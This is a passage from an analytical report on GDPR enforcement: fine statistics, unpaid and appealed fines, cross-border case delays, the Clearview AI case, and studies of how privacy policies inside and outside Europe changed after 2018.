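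Business customers can enforce a rule by contract, as the French maker of medical devices did with its supplier in Nairobi. If the supplier promised to comply and didn't, the customer can withhold payment or cancel, and it only needs to prove a breach of contract. Public buyers can make compliance a condition of bidding, which shuts out companies that don't comply before they sell anything. An insurer may ask for evidence of compliance before it covers a company's liability, and charge more without it. Investors care because whoever buys a firm can inherit problems from its past breaches. A founder who hopes to sell a start-up to a larger company therefore has a reason to keep good records even in years when no regulator acts.

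Suppose the company in Seoul expects to lose €3 million in European contracts if it ignores the rule. A 1% chance of a fine raises the expected cost of ignoring it to €6 million, so the company complies. If it expected to lose more than €5 million in contracts, it would comply even without a regulator. But these losses partly depend on public enforcement, as the contract with the Nairobi supplier did.

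The law can also change what people regard as proper conduct. Thornton and colleagues compare some companies to a driver in an unfamiliar city who obeys the speed limit without knowing how many police are on the road. These companies hear that a rule exists, assume that breaking it is risky and wrong, and comply. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a text that predates the GDPR, similarly distinguishes firms that break data protection law on purpose and need the threat of penalties from firms that do not understand the law and need information. For the second group, a well-known law with no fines may be quite effective.

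### Market access, penalties or both

Three hypotheses could explain why companies comply with a European law. Under the market access hypothesis, they comply because the law is a condition of selling in Europe, and the odds of a sanction make little difference. This is simpler than Bradford's theory, which requires a regulator able to punish. Under the penalty hypothesis, companies respond to the odds and size of sanctions, and the value of the European market matters little as long as the regulator can collect. Under the joint hypothesis, companies comply only if they have a lot to lose in Europe and a credible chance of losing it.

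All three concern compliance inside Europe. Whether a company also follows the rule in other countries depends on the cost of treating markets differently and on its customers there.

| Test | Market access | Penalty | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies change by the date the duty applies, even if nobody can fine them yet | Companies change when fining powers start and after the first cases | Companies with large European sales change first, once enforcement looks credible |
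| Similar laws, different regulators | Conduct is the same wherever the markets are equally valuable | Compliance is better under the more active regulator, even in a small market | An active regulator makes a difference mainly where companies have much to lose |
| A fine on one company | Other companies do nothing new | Others under the same regulator change within months, and the effect fades | Others change if they sell a lot in that market |
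| A postponed deadline | Preparation continues, because compliance will still be a condition of selling | Preparation stops until the new date is near | Preparation slows, least among companies with large European sales |

The market access hypothesis would fail if companies with large European sales left clear duties unmet for years and then complied soon after the first fines. The penalty hypothesis would fail if companies made expensive changes while everyone knew that no sanction was possible, and kept them when a sanction became less likely. It would also be weakened if competitors ignored a large and well-publicized fine. The joint hypothesis would fail if either market access or a credible threat of a penalty were enough alone, for instance if companies with huge European sales made costly changes under a regulator that had been inactive for a decade. It is the hardest to refute because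 its supporters can always say afterward that the threat was credible enough. They need to choose a measure of credibility beforehand, such as the number of staff or opened cases.

None of the four tests is conclusive. Companies may prepare before fining powers begin, as some may have done in 2025. Redesigning a product takes longer than writing a policy, so early work on products is better evidence of fear than early work on documents is of any motive. A postponement moves the condition of selling and the threat of a fine to the same later date, so it does little to show which one influences companies unless customers keep demanding compliance in the meantime.

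Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, found better compliance where data protection authorities had been more active, as the penalty hypothesis predicts. But those countries may also be ones where people complain more or companies were already more careful. For that reason, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which groups websites by when their main country's regulator first acted, uses the comparison only as description. A fine on one company is a better test because competitors usually don't choose when it happens. Researchers can then compare competitors under the same regulator with similar companies outside its reach.

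## How much the GDPR is enforced

Testing the penalty hypothesis on the GDPR requires knowing what penalties companies had reason to expect. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), an annual count by the law firm DLA Piper, covers the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK. It puts total fines from May 2018 to January 2026 at about €7.1 billion, including €1.2 billion in the latest year. But a few decisions against a few companies make up most of that total, and governments have never received most of the money.

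### Which countries and which companies

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, publishes official figures in its annual report. The table shows DLA Piper's totals beside the official figures for 2025 (EDPB, 2026).

| Country | Fines since May 2018 | Share of total | Number of fines in 2025 | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €4.04 billion | 57% | 4 | €531 million |
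| France | €1.13 billion | 16% | 84 | €487 million |
| Luxembourg | €747 million | 11% | 7 | €0.2 million |
| Netherlands | €350 million | 5% | 4 | €1.2 million |
| Italy | €277 million | 4% | 190 | €15 million |
| Germany | €137 million | 2% | 499 | €48 million |
| Spain | €135 million | 2% | 324 | €45 million |

Ireland has the highest total because most of the big American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Almost all of Luxembourg's total comes from one €746 million fine against Amazon, which a court has since annulled. DLA Piper warns that the French figure may be too high because it includes fines under a separate law on electronic privacy, such as those over cookies.

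The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists every fine it has imposed. In the April 2026 version, Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp account for €2.85 billion, or 40% of DLA Piper's total for all of Europe. TikTok was fined €875 million and LinkedIn €310 million. The other 23 fines went to Twitter and to Irish organizations such as banks, universities, councils and charities, and total less than €4 million.

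Total fines grew slowly. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) gives €1.56 billion for the year from January 2022 and €1.78 billion for the next. The following two years brought about €1.2 billion each. The first three and a half years of the law brought only roughly €1.4 billion, more than half of it from Amazon's fine. The AI Office has had its powers to fine model providers for four months, and four months into the GDPR there had been almost no fines.

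*Numbers and Figures* (2026), from another law firm, CMS, records 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. The Amazon fine, which CMS dropped from its ranking after the annulment, probably accounts for most of the €1 billion gap between the two firms' totals. The ten largest fines on CMS's list make up 0.4% of the decisions but total €4.2 billion, or 69% of the money. The average fine is €2.3 million, or about €0.7 million without those ten.

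The trackers agree much less on the number of fines than on their total value. The official table lists 2,161 fines for 2025 alone, while CMS's database grew by only 440 between its last two annual reports. apd.cat's *Europe imposed more than 330 sanctions for data protection in 2025* (2026) counts even fewer, though its total of about €1.15 billion almost matches the official one. The trackers miss small fines that authorities never announce. Slovakia imposed 542 fines in 2025, more than any other country, and they averaged €865. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) explains that in some countries publishing a decision counts as a separate sanction, so authorities are reluctant to publish. Unannounced fines may correct the companies that pay them, but they cannot change what competitors expect because competitors never hear about them.

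### Meta's €1.2 billion fine against its turnover

In May 2023 the Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine, for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States without enough protection from American surveillance. Meta reported revenue of $116.6 billion for 2022, so the maximum fine under the GDPR, 4% of revenue, was about $4.7 billion. The actual fine was worth $1.31 billion at the time, which is 28% of the maximum and 1.1% of revenue, or about four days' worth.

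The decision also ordered Meta to suspend further transfers within five months. Because Meta's service depends on moving data between continents, that could have cost it more than the fine. But in July 2023, before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new framework for transfers to the United States, which gave Meta another legal basis. Meta appealed, and the fine remains unpaid.

Whether this fine could deter Meta depends on how it compares with the profit Meta made from the transfers, or with the cost of keeping European data in Europe, rather than with Meta's revenue, against which even this fine looks small. Neither figure is public. If either was several billion euros, paying the fine would have been cheaper than complying, even if Meta had been certain of being fined.

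### What happens to a complaint

Most GDPR cases start with a complaint from a member of the public, and very few end in a fine. The Austrian campaign group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, analysed the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023 in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). The 1.3% is an average, and national rates included 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

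Official Irish figures for 2025 are lower still. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734. It imposed four fines, about one for every 2,900 cases concluded.

noyb files complaints for a living and chose the least flattering measure. Many complaints involve no breach, and many others end when the company hands over or deletes the data, which may be all the person wanted. An authority can also reprimand a company or order it to change. noyb's comparison with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022 is weak too, since a camera can prove speeding in a second. The huge differences between countries are harder to explain away. Companies in the Netherlands can hardly be 200 times as law-abiding as companies in Slovakia.

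The risk of a fine also varies widely around the average. The Irish list has nine entries for Meta and WhatsApp, so fines have been almost routine for them. For a medium-sized French retailer, the chance in any one case was around one in a thousand. Most European companies faced a lower chance of a fine than the 1.7% at which the company in Seoul began to comply, and the fine would have been much smaller.

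In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine on their own company would push its decision makers toward compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. The second figure is close to the 63% that Thornton and colleagues found among American facilities. Both figures are self-reported, and privacy staff have an interest in telling management that fines matter.

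### Fines that nobody has paid

By April 2026, the Data Protection Commission had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the fines it had imposed, and €17 million of that came from a single 2022 fine on Meta. All its other fines of €5 million or more, worth just over €4 billion, are under appeal.

Irish law explains much of this. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the appeal ends. After confirmation, the company has 28 days to pay the Irish state. Companies have paid every fine on the list that a court has confirmed, but the courts have not yet finished with any of the large ones. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that companies had still paid barely €20 million of the fines, which by then totaled about €4.5 billion.

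Part of the delay comes from the EU's courts. WhatsApp received a €225 million fine in 2021 and challenged the EDPB decision behind it. The EU courts took until February 2026 to decide whether the company could bring that challenge. At the end of 2025, Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok had seven more challenges to binding EDPB decisions pending at the EU's General Court.

Appeals can also succeed. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon in 2021 over its targeted advertising and ordered it to change its practices. A lower court upheld the fine in 2025, but the Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026. The EU's top court had changed the case law on fines, and the CNPD now has to examine whether Amazon was at least negligent. According to the CNPD (2026), the Administrative Court agreed with nearly all of its findings on the breaches and noted that Amazon had obeyed the order before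 the hearing. Amazon therefore changed its advertising practices in Europe and has so far paid nothing. The order or the fear that a large fine would stand may have led to the change, but the public record doesn't show which.

Delay lowers the expected penalty even when the regulator eventually wins. If the company in Seoul expected to pay its €300 million fine ten years after the breach, and valued money at 8% a year, the fine would be equivalent to about €139 million today. Compliance would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a fine were at least 3.6%, rather than 1.7%.

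### Slow cases across borders

When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. It spares companies 27 parallel investigations and puts most of the largest cases in Dublin.

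Google's latest fine shows that GDPR enforcement can take years. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 21 September that it was fining the company €403 million over location data. The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) traces the case to complaints from 2018 and reports that Google had already changed how it handles user data before the fine. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that the inquiry opened in 2020. Google could have made the changes in response to the investigation, or for its own reasons during those eight years.

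The early record was worse. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, counted 28 fines in cross-border cases in four and a half years. Of the 159 enforcement measures in cross-border cases, 64% were reprimands. Other countries' authorities had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in these cases to get tougher ones, while only one other country had been overruled this way, and only once. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association* adds that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an amicable settlement with the company.

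The pace has picked up since. The authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures in 2025 and reached 572 final decisions. Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 annual report recent trends* reports 982 procedures for 2024 and a second year without a binding EDPB decision. The EDPB takes the lack of binding decisions as a sign that national authorities now agree more often. It could also mean that they have stopped challenging each other, but Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 suggests that other authorities had not given up on its regulator.

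Limited budgets partly explain the delays. The authorities' combined budget in 2022 was €327 million, about one day of Meta's revenue that year. But budgets had roughly doubled since 2016, and noyb argues that the extra money has achieved little. It cites the Dutch authority, whose budget rose by 62% in four years to almost €37 million in 2023, when it imposed only €1.98 million in fines. In 2024, however, the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million, nearly eight times its annual budget. Large investigations take years, so one year's fines are a poor measure of what a budget achieves.

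The EU has passed a regulation on GDPR procedure to address the delays. It has been in force since January 2026 and will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in a normal cross-border case, and up to 12 more in a complex one. Under those limits, a draft decision in the Google inquiry would have been due by early 2023 at the latest. The regulation doesn't change appeals, so it should speed up decisions much more than the payment of fines.

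### Clearview AI and companies with nothing in Europe

All of these cases involve companies with offices, staff and customers in Europe. Clearview AI, an American firm that collects images of faces for police searches, has none of these. In May 2021, activists including noyb and Privacy International filed complaints against it in five countries. Clearview said it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021).

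Because Clearview has no European establishment, the one-stop shop doesn't apply and each authority can act alone. Six of them did.

| Country | Year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million fine |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| France | 2022 | €20 million fine, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the order that came with it |
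| Austria | 2023 | Order to delete data, with no fine |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million fine |

PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* (2025) puts Clearview's total fines at about €100 million. Clearview has paid none of the EU fines, according to noyb, and CyberInsider reported in 2025 that it was still processing Europeans' data. The case is the closest in the GDPR's record to a controlled trial of fines that regulators have no means of collecting, and the company's conduct toward Europeans barely changed. But it doesn't help to choose between the three hypotheses, since all of them predict that a company with no European sales or assets would ignore the law.

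The UK is the only country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. It won in 2023, when a tribunal held that the law did not cover a company serving only foreign police forces. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back down, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) covers Privacy International's argument that serving foreign police does not exempt a company. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behavior. Such monitoring is one of the two grounds on which the law can apply to a foreign company. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports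 that Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. The company apparently took that order more seriously than the £7.5 million fine.

After fines failed, Clearview's opponents turned to its managers. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. The managers could face prison, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The Dutch authority had already said in 2024 that it would look into whether the directors were personally liable. Personal liability would put executives who want to travel to Europe at risk, even if the company has nothing to lose there.

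Regulators can also act against European customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and such fines are easy to collect because the customer is in the EU. They can keep a product out of Europe, but they can't remove Europeans' faces from a database in the United States.

CMS writes in its 2026 report that enforcement against companies outside the EU is "functioning effectively". That may be right for companies with European revenue, but Clearview is strong evidence against it for companies without any. The same problem will come up with AI developers, because a small foreign company can now offer a chatbot to Europeans without opening an office there. In 2025 the EDPB widened its ChatGPT task force to cover all generative AI, and the authorities use it to coordinate investigations of companies with no European establishment.

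### Enforced, under-enforced or selectively enforced

Regulators defend their enforcement records. Ireland's Data Protection Commission told RTÉ (2026) that most of its unpaid fines were under appeal in the Irish courts, which is true and outside its control. The CNPD considers Amazon's compliance more important than the fine. The Irish commission also points to changes it obtained without a fine. It recommended safeguards before Meta trained its AI models on Europeans' public posts, and it says Meta made significant improvements as a result.

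These replies show that the GDPR is enforced to some extent. Thousands of organisations receive fines each year, and orders have changed how at least one very large company handles data. "Under-enforced" is accurate for the ordinary complaint, which almost never leads to a fine and often takes years, but enforcement is too uneven for the term to describe the GDPR as a whole. Meta has faced many decisions, while most companies have never heard from a regulator. A Slovak business is far more likely to be fined than a Dutch one, though the fine will probably be trivial. Clearview has received larger fines than almost any company of its size and has lost nothing by ignoring them in the EU.

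The GDPR is better described as selectively enforced than as unenforced. The location of headquarters, national habits and the complaints that activists choose to bring explain most of the pattern, so nobody need have planned it. Litigation by noyb, an activist organisation in Vienna, led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023, or almost 40%.

GDPR enforcement varies too much between companies to be a useful single measure for testing why they comply. A large platform based in Dublin could expect a fine eventually, but so far in the future that the fine might matter less than the order that came with it. A shop outside the EU with a few European customers could expect never to hear from a regulator. If both changed their practices in 2018, fear of a fine can't be the whole reason.

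## What privacy policies outside Europe said after the GDPR

Many companies changed something in 2018, and the change is easiest to see in their privacy policies, the notices that set out what personal data a company collects, why, and what users can do about it. The GDPR requires these notices to state, among other things, the legal basis for using the data and the user's rights to see, correct, delete and move it. Policies are public and the Internet Archive keeps old copies, so researchers can compare thousands of them from before and after the law. Outsiders find it much harder to observe what companies do with the data, so a good deal of the evidence on whether the GDPR spread beyond Europe is about what the policies say.

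### The rush of May 2018

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, a total of 6,759 sites. They scanned the sites at least monthly from January to October 2018 and took older versions from the Internet Archive. Companies had two years to prepare, but in archived copies of about 800 sites for each year, more than 60% made no change to their policies in 2016 or 2017. Half of all sites updated their policies in the month before the law began to apply on 25 May 2018, when no regulator had yet fined anyone under it. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 did so in the month after the deadline.

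Some companies had started earlier. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 by late May. Part of the earlier growth may be due to which sites the Internet Archive kept. The new text was recognizably about the GDPR. For example, the share of policies mentioning "legitimate interest", one of the law's legal grounds for using data without consent, rose from 7% in January to 19% in May. The number of trackers on the average site stayed the same.

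This is mainly evidence about Europe, because the sample consists of sites that Europeans visit and the researchers browsed from a data centre in Germany. A company that shows different policies in different regions would have shown them its European one.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared 6,278 English-language policies in two overlapping sets, one from sites popular in EU countries and one from the most visited sites across 25 topics and world regions. It used the last stable version of each policy before the GDPR and the latest version up to May 2019. More than 45% of the policies changed between March and July 2018.

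| Change after the GDPR | EU set | Global set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | +35% | +25% |
| Number of sentences | +33% | +22% |
| Coverage of how long the company keeps data | +52% | +31% |
| Coverage of users' access to their data | +21% | +13% |
| Policies that improved on seven compliance tests (average) | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Policies that got worse on them (average) | 10.3% | 7.1% |

The policies' length grew much more than their compliance did. The share of policies that improved exceeded the share that got worse by about five percentage points in the EU set and under four in the global one. Linden and colleagues also asked 470 people to rate how attractive and simple the policies looked in screenshots, without reading them. These ratings improved for the EU set but didn't change significantly for the global set.

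The global set includes European sites, and many of the others have European users and had to rewrite their policies for them, so it isn't a sample of companies beyond the GDPR's reach. A policy that grew by 25% might have given people in Brazil or Canada new rights or added a long section on the rights of Europeans, and a word count can't show which.

### One policy, two sets of rights

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, updated its American privacy policy in 2018 with a list of options that included seeing, correcting, deleting and moving one's data. The policy offered these options only to users in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

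Frankenreiter designed his study of privacy policies to catch cases like this. He collected the policies of 693 websites roughly once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. The sample consisted of 357 popular American sites with operators based outside the EU and 336 leading sites in Germany and the United Kingdom. For the American sites, he collected the versions shown to Americans. Coders read the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites as they stood on 2 April and 1 October 2018. They checked for nine items that the GDPR requires, seven on user rights and two on the legal basis for collecting data, and recorded whether each was present for everyone, present for Europeans only, or absent.

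By October 2018, 52 of the 150 American sites (34.7%) met more than half of the nine items for European users, and 10 (6.7%) did so for American users. Anything a site offered to everyone also counted for Europeans, so the 10 sites are among the 52. This means that about one in five of the American sites that made a serious attempt to comply for Europeans did the same for Americans. The average American site met 2.98 of the nine items for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

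Only 58 of the 150 American services gave Europeans stronger rights. The other 92 treated both groups alike, and at least 82 of those met no more than half of the items for any user. Frankenreiter's claim about "most" services holds for the 70 sites that strengthened their policies between April and October, most of which reserved at least some of the new protections for Europeans.

The size of the GDPR's apparent influence on American sites depends heavily on the test.

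| Test | American sites that met it |
|---|---|
| Added any new text, April to July 2018 | 63% of 357 |
| Added at least 10% new text | 50% of 357 |
| Replaced more than 75% of the text, as Google and Facebook did | 18% of 357 |
| Met most of the nine items for Europeans, October 2018 | 35% of 150 |
| Met most of the nine items for Americans, October 2018 | 7% of 150 |

Frankenreiter also compared 67 services in his data that had both an American and a European policy. Between April and July 2018, the European versions gained on average 13.7 percentage points more new text than the American ones, and at 33 services the gap was at least five points. Amazon rewrote its policies for Germany and the United Kingdom on 22 May 2018 but didn't change its American one. WhatsApp posted a new policy on its German site in April 2018, with a long passage on GDPR rights, and didn't change its American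 policy until January 2020. Both are clear examples of the Brussels shield. In April 2018, WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, also announced new privacy protections for users everywhere, so the group took both approaches at once and evidently could run separate policies when it wanted to.

Among the 70 sites that strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same protections. His model predicts that an online shop with 113 million visits a month would do so with a probability of about 40%, against 24% for one with 22 million. If sites extended European rules mainly to avoid the cost of treating users differently, smaller sites should do it more often, because they have fewer users over whom to spread that cost. The share of visitors who came from Europe had no significant effect. Dating and adult sites were far more likely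 to treat everyone alike, at a predicted 81% for a site otherwise similar to the smaller shop. Seventy sites split among several industries are too few for precise estimates, but the higher figure for dating and adult sites makes sense, since people on a dating site have good reason to care who sees their data.

He suggests two motives for the largest companies. Users may worry more about companies they regard as powerful, or the companies may have hoped to persuade American politicians that the United States needed no privacy law. In an essay for ProMarket, he notes that Facebook announced its worldwide changes in the middle of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of its users. Under either explanation, a company could withdraw the extra rights once the pressure eased. Airbnb did something similar. Its April 2018 policy let any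 user ask it to erase their personal information, but from January 2019 the policy offered complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Why another study found more spillover

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found much more support for the Brussels effect. They hand-coded the policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two professors. They had repeatedly found GDPR-style terms in American policies while working on their earlier study, *Contracting for Personal Data*. Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automated Boilerplate*, summarize Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's result as at least partial GDPR influence on more than half of the American policies.

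Most of the conflict with Frankenreiter comes from what each side counted. A firm that publishes one policy worldwide, with a clause limiting deletion to Europeans, could belong to the 75%, but Frankenreiter's coders would record it as favoring Europeans. "At least partly influenced" is also a much easier standard to meet than more than half of nine items for Americans. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis chose firms that had websites for both markets, whereas some of Frankenreiter's popular American sites may have had little business in Europe. Both results can be true if firms usually keep one document, borrow some European terms for everyone, and rarely give Americans the full set. Davis told NYU Law that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR, and that compliance isn't perfect in Europe either.

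Researchers still disagree about why firms extend European terms to users elsewhere. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think the cost of running different standards in one firm explains their data, and they find that firms are more likely to extend terms that cost little to honor. Frankenreiter thinks that telling users apart is easy and that cost explains little. The two views are easier to reconcile if the savings from uniform terms depend on the type of duty. Using one document saves lawyers' time and the work of updating two texts. Honoring deletion requests from American users, however, is a continuing expense, and a firm can avoid it with one sentence limiting the right to Europeans. A firm that minimizes its costs would then do what Pinterest did.

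Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also report that fear of sanctions doesn't explain the spillover. They considered only the fear that a regulator might somehow apply a firm's American policy to EU residents and punish the firm for it. Their result therefore concerns why firms extend European terms to Americans. It doesn't show whether fear of a fine made the same firms adopt those terms in Europe.

The strongest predictor of spillover in their data is an office or other physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff in Europe pass their norms on to American colleagues, and Marotta-Wurgler describes the American arm of a global firm hearing from Europe that the GDPR is a big deal. That is plausible, but a European office has other effects too. The GDPR covers data handling connected with an EU establishment wherever the computers are, so a firm with an office there may be less sure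 where its obligations end. It also has assets that a regulator can seize, unlike Clearview AI. The link between an EU office and spillover could therefore reflect professional norms, legal uncertainty or the risk of a fine that regulators can collect.

### Policies since 2018

By 2026, large companies routinely addressed readers in different jurisdictions separately within a single privacy policy. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, audited the main English-language policies of 123 large companies, collected in January 2026. He looked for practices, such as selling data or collecting biometric information, that a policy describes specifically under a heading like "California Residents" or "EU/UK Users" but only vaguely in its general part. He found possible cases at 77 companies, or 62.6%. The count fell to 54, or 44%, when he included only the kinds of practice for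 which he could check his method against earlier human coding.

These percentages are rough, and Brackin presents the audit as a source of hypotheses. He picked prominent companies instead of a random sample, used three language models to classify the text, and refined their instructions on the same policies he was analyzing. Some policies may differ by region because the company's practices do, as when it stores European data in Ireland. Many of the regional sections respond to California or Illinois law, so the audit measures the combined effect of several laws.

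It does distinguish between rights and disclosures, which the 2018 studies do not. A company can limit a right to Europeans, but anyone can read what its policy discloses. For example, if the European section discloses that the company profiles users automatically, a reader in Texas can learn this too, provided she reads a section labeled as being for Europeans. Brackin expects most people to skip that section, though he didn't test this.

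Switzerland revised its data protection act along GDPR lines, effective September 2023. Nenadic and Rodriguez collected privacy policies from a stratified sample of 90,000 Swiss websites about a week before the change and again about a month after it. They used GPT-5 to score the policies and checked the method against 120 policies that people had annotated in four languages. Compliance rose among purely local sites and also among sites with users in the EU, even though the GDPR had presumably covered many of the latter for five years.

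*Overcoming Language Barriers*, a 2026 journal article on the same reform, reports increases both in the disclosures that Swiss law requires and in those it doesn't. For example, more policies mentioned rights to deletion or portability, which Swiss law doesn't oblige companies to tell users about. The *de jure* spread of the GDPR apparently brought some *de facto* spread with it. The two texts on the reform give matching figures on several points and probably draw on the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

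Software may explain part of this. Some small firms use policy generators, which assemble a document from prepared clauses based on the firm's answers to a series of questions. Nenadic and Rodriguez found that 18% of local Swiss sites disclosed using one, and that policies made this way scored up to 15 percentage points higher on compliance. Firms that use a generator may be more careful to begin with, so the tool may not have caused the whole difference. But a bakery in Bern with a full list of GDPR rights on its website may never have decided to offer them, because the generator's supplier wrote the list.

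### What matching words prove

A company that adds GDPR terms to its privacy policy for Americans shows that someone there knew about the law and was willing to make a written promise. The promise has legal force even without a federal privacy statute, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own policy. In April 2018, for example, Facebook told users worldwide that it would use face recognition only if they turned the feature on. Europeans had to opt in, but according to the US government's complaint, the feature was already on for many Americans. The complaint was part of the case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

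The same case shows how much a company's wording and conduct can differ. A comparison of Facebook's policies in 2018 would have found global convergence on this point. Around the same time, Facebook replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Those users kept much the same text but lost their contractual link to a company that European regulators could reach.

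Frankenreiter argues that privacy policies are a fair guide to what companies do, because breaking one's own policy is risky and the privacy professionals he interviewed regarded large deviations as rare. They also dismissed the idea that companies quietly give everybody the rights their policies reserve for Europeans. His argument is reasonable for explicit promises, such as deletion on request, but weaker for vague statements about how a company uses data, which are hard to break.

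Longer privacy policies don't necessarily mean better protection. Ramadorai, Uettwiller and Walther (2025), in *Privacy policies and consumer data extraction*, followed more than 5,000 American firms from 2016 to 2023. Policies became longer, easier to find and more transparent, but firms didn't necessarily collect less data. Larger firms, which collect more data, also wrote longer policies, and Ramadorai and colleagues interpret the extra length as legal protection for the firm. If so, a study that used word counts to measure the GDPR's benefits abroad could give its highest scores to the firms that collect the most data. Policies were also growing before the GDPR. Wagner (2022) found that policies got longer and harder to read from 1996 to 2021, especially after new laws took effect.

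Privacy policies can also understate change, because a company may change how it handles data without updating its policy. Frankenreiter acknowledges that his method misses changes to website design, which are harder to limit to Europeans than a right to deletion. Policy texts therefore probably overstate the spread of rights that a company can grant country by country and understate the spread of changes built into the product. Researchers could check those rights directly by sending the same deletion request from Ohio and from Lisbon and comparing the responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), who reviewed research up to March 2022 in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, point out more generally that whether the law protects people is a wider question than whether companies score well on compliance measures.

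### The deadline and the fines that came later

The rush of privacy policy changes in May 2018 shows that companies didn't wait to see a fine before they acted. It doesn't show whether they wanted to keep selling in Europe or feared penalties, because the GDPR's duties and the power to fine companies for breaching them both took effect on 25 May, so either motive gave companies the same deadline. The cost of the change doesn't distinguish the motives either, since a new policy is cheap enough to be worth writing even under a barely enforced law.

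The period after the deadline provides better evidence about enforcement. Among the sites that Degeling and colleagues followed, the share with a privacy policy rose by 4.9 percentage points between January and late May 2018 and by only about one more point by October. In Frankenreiter's data, which extend almost a year and a half past the deadline, American policies grew by an average of 410 words in the two weeks from 21 May 2018, more than ten times the growth in any two weeks outside May and June of that year. Regulators issued their first GDPR fines during the period these data cover, but no second wave of rewriting followed.

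This is evidence that early fines did not change policy texts, but it shows little beyond that. The average across hundreds of sites could hide changes at a few close competitors of a fined company. The largest fines came after the series ended, and companies that had already rewritten their policies had less left to add.

The Swiss reform produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. Privacy policies improved within about a month of the new law, too soon for enforcement to have had much effect. Fear of fines could still have contributed, because Swiss law fines individuals instead of companies, which gives managers a personal reason to meet the deadline.

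Many companies also did not respond to the deadline. Of the sites popular in the EU that had no privacy policy in January 2018, 350 had added one by the end of May and 931 had not. Even among Frankenreiter's German and British sites, all bound by the law, 23 of 96 still met fewer than half of the nine items in October. Some companies may not have known the rules. Others may have decided to risk breaking them, and a regulator would have to do more than announce a date to change their behavior.

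## What websites did when regulators acted

A privacy policy contains a website's promises, but researchers can also observe some of the site's conduct by recording the connections a visitor's browser makes to other companies' servers when a page loads. Many of these connections involve trackers, pieces of third-party code that follow people from site to site so that advertisers can build profiles of them. European law requires sites to ask before they use most trackers, which they usually do with a consent banner. Trackers bring in advertising money, so giving them up costs a site far more than rewriting its policy. Trackers and banners are therefore a good place to check whether fear of regulators changes what companies do as well as what they write.

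### A consent rule with small fines

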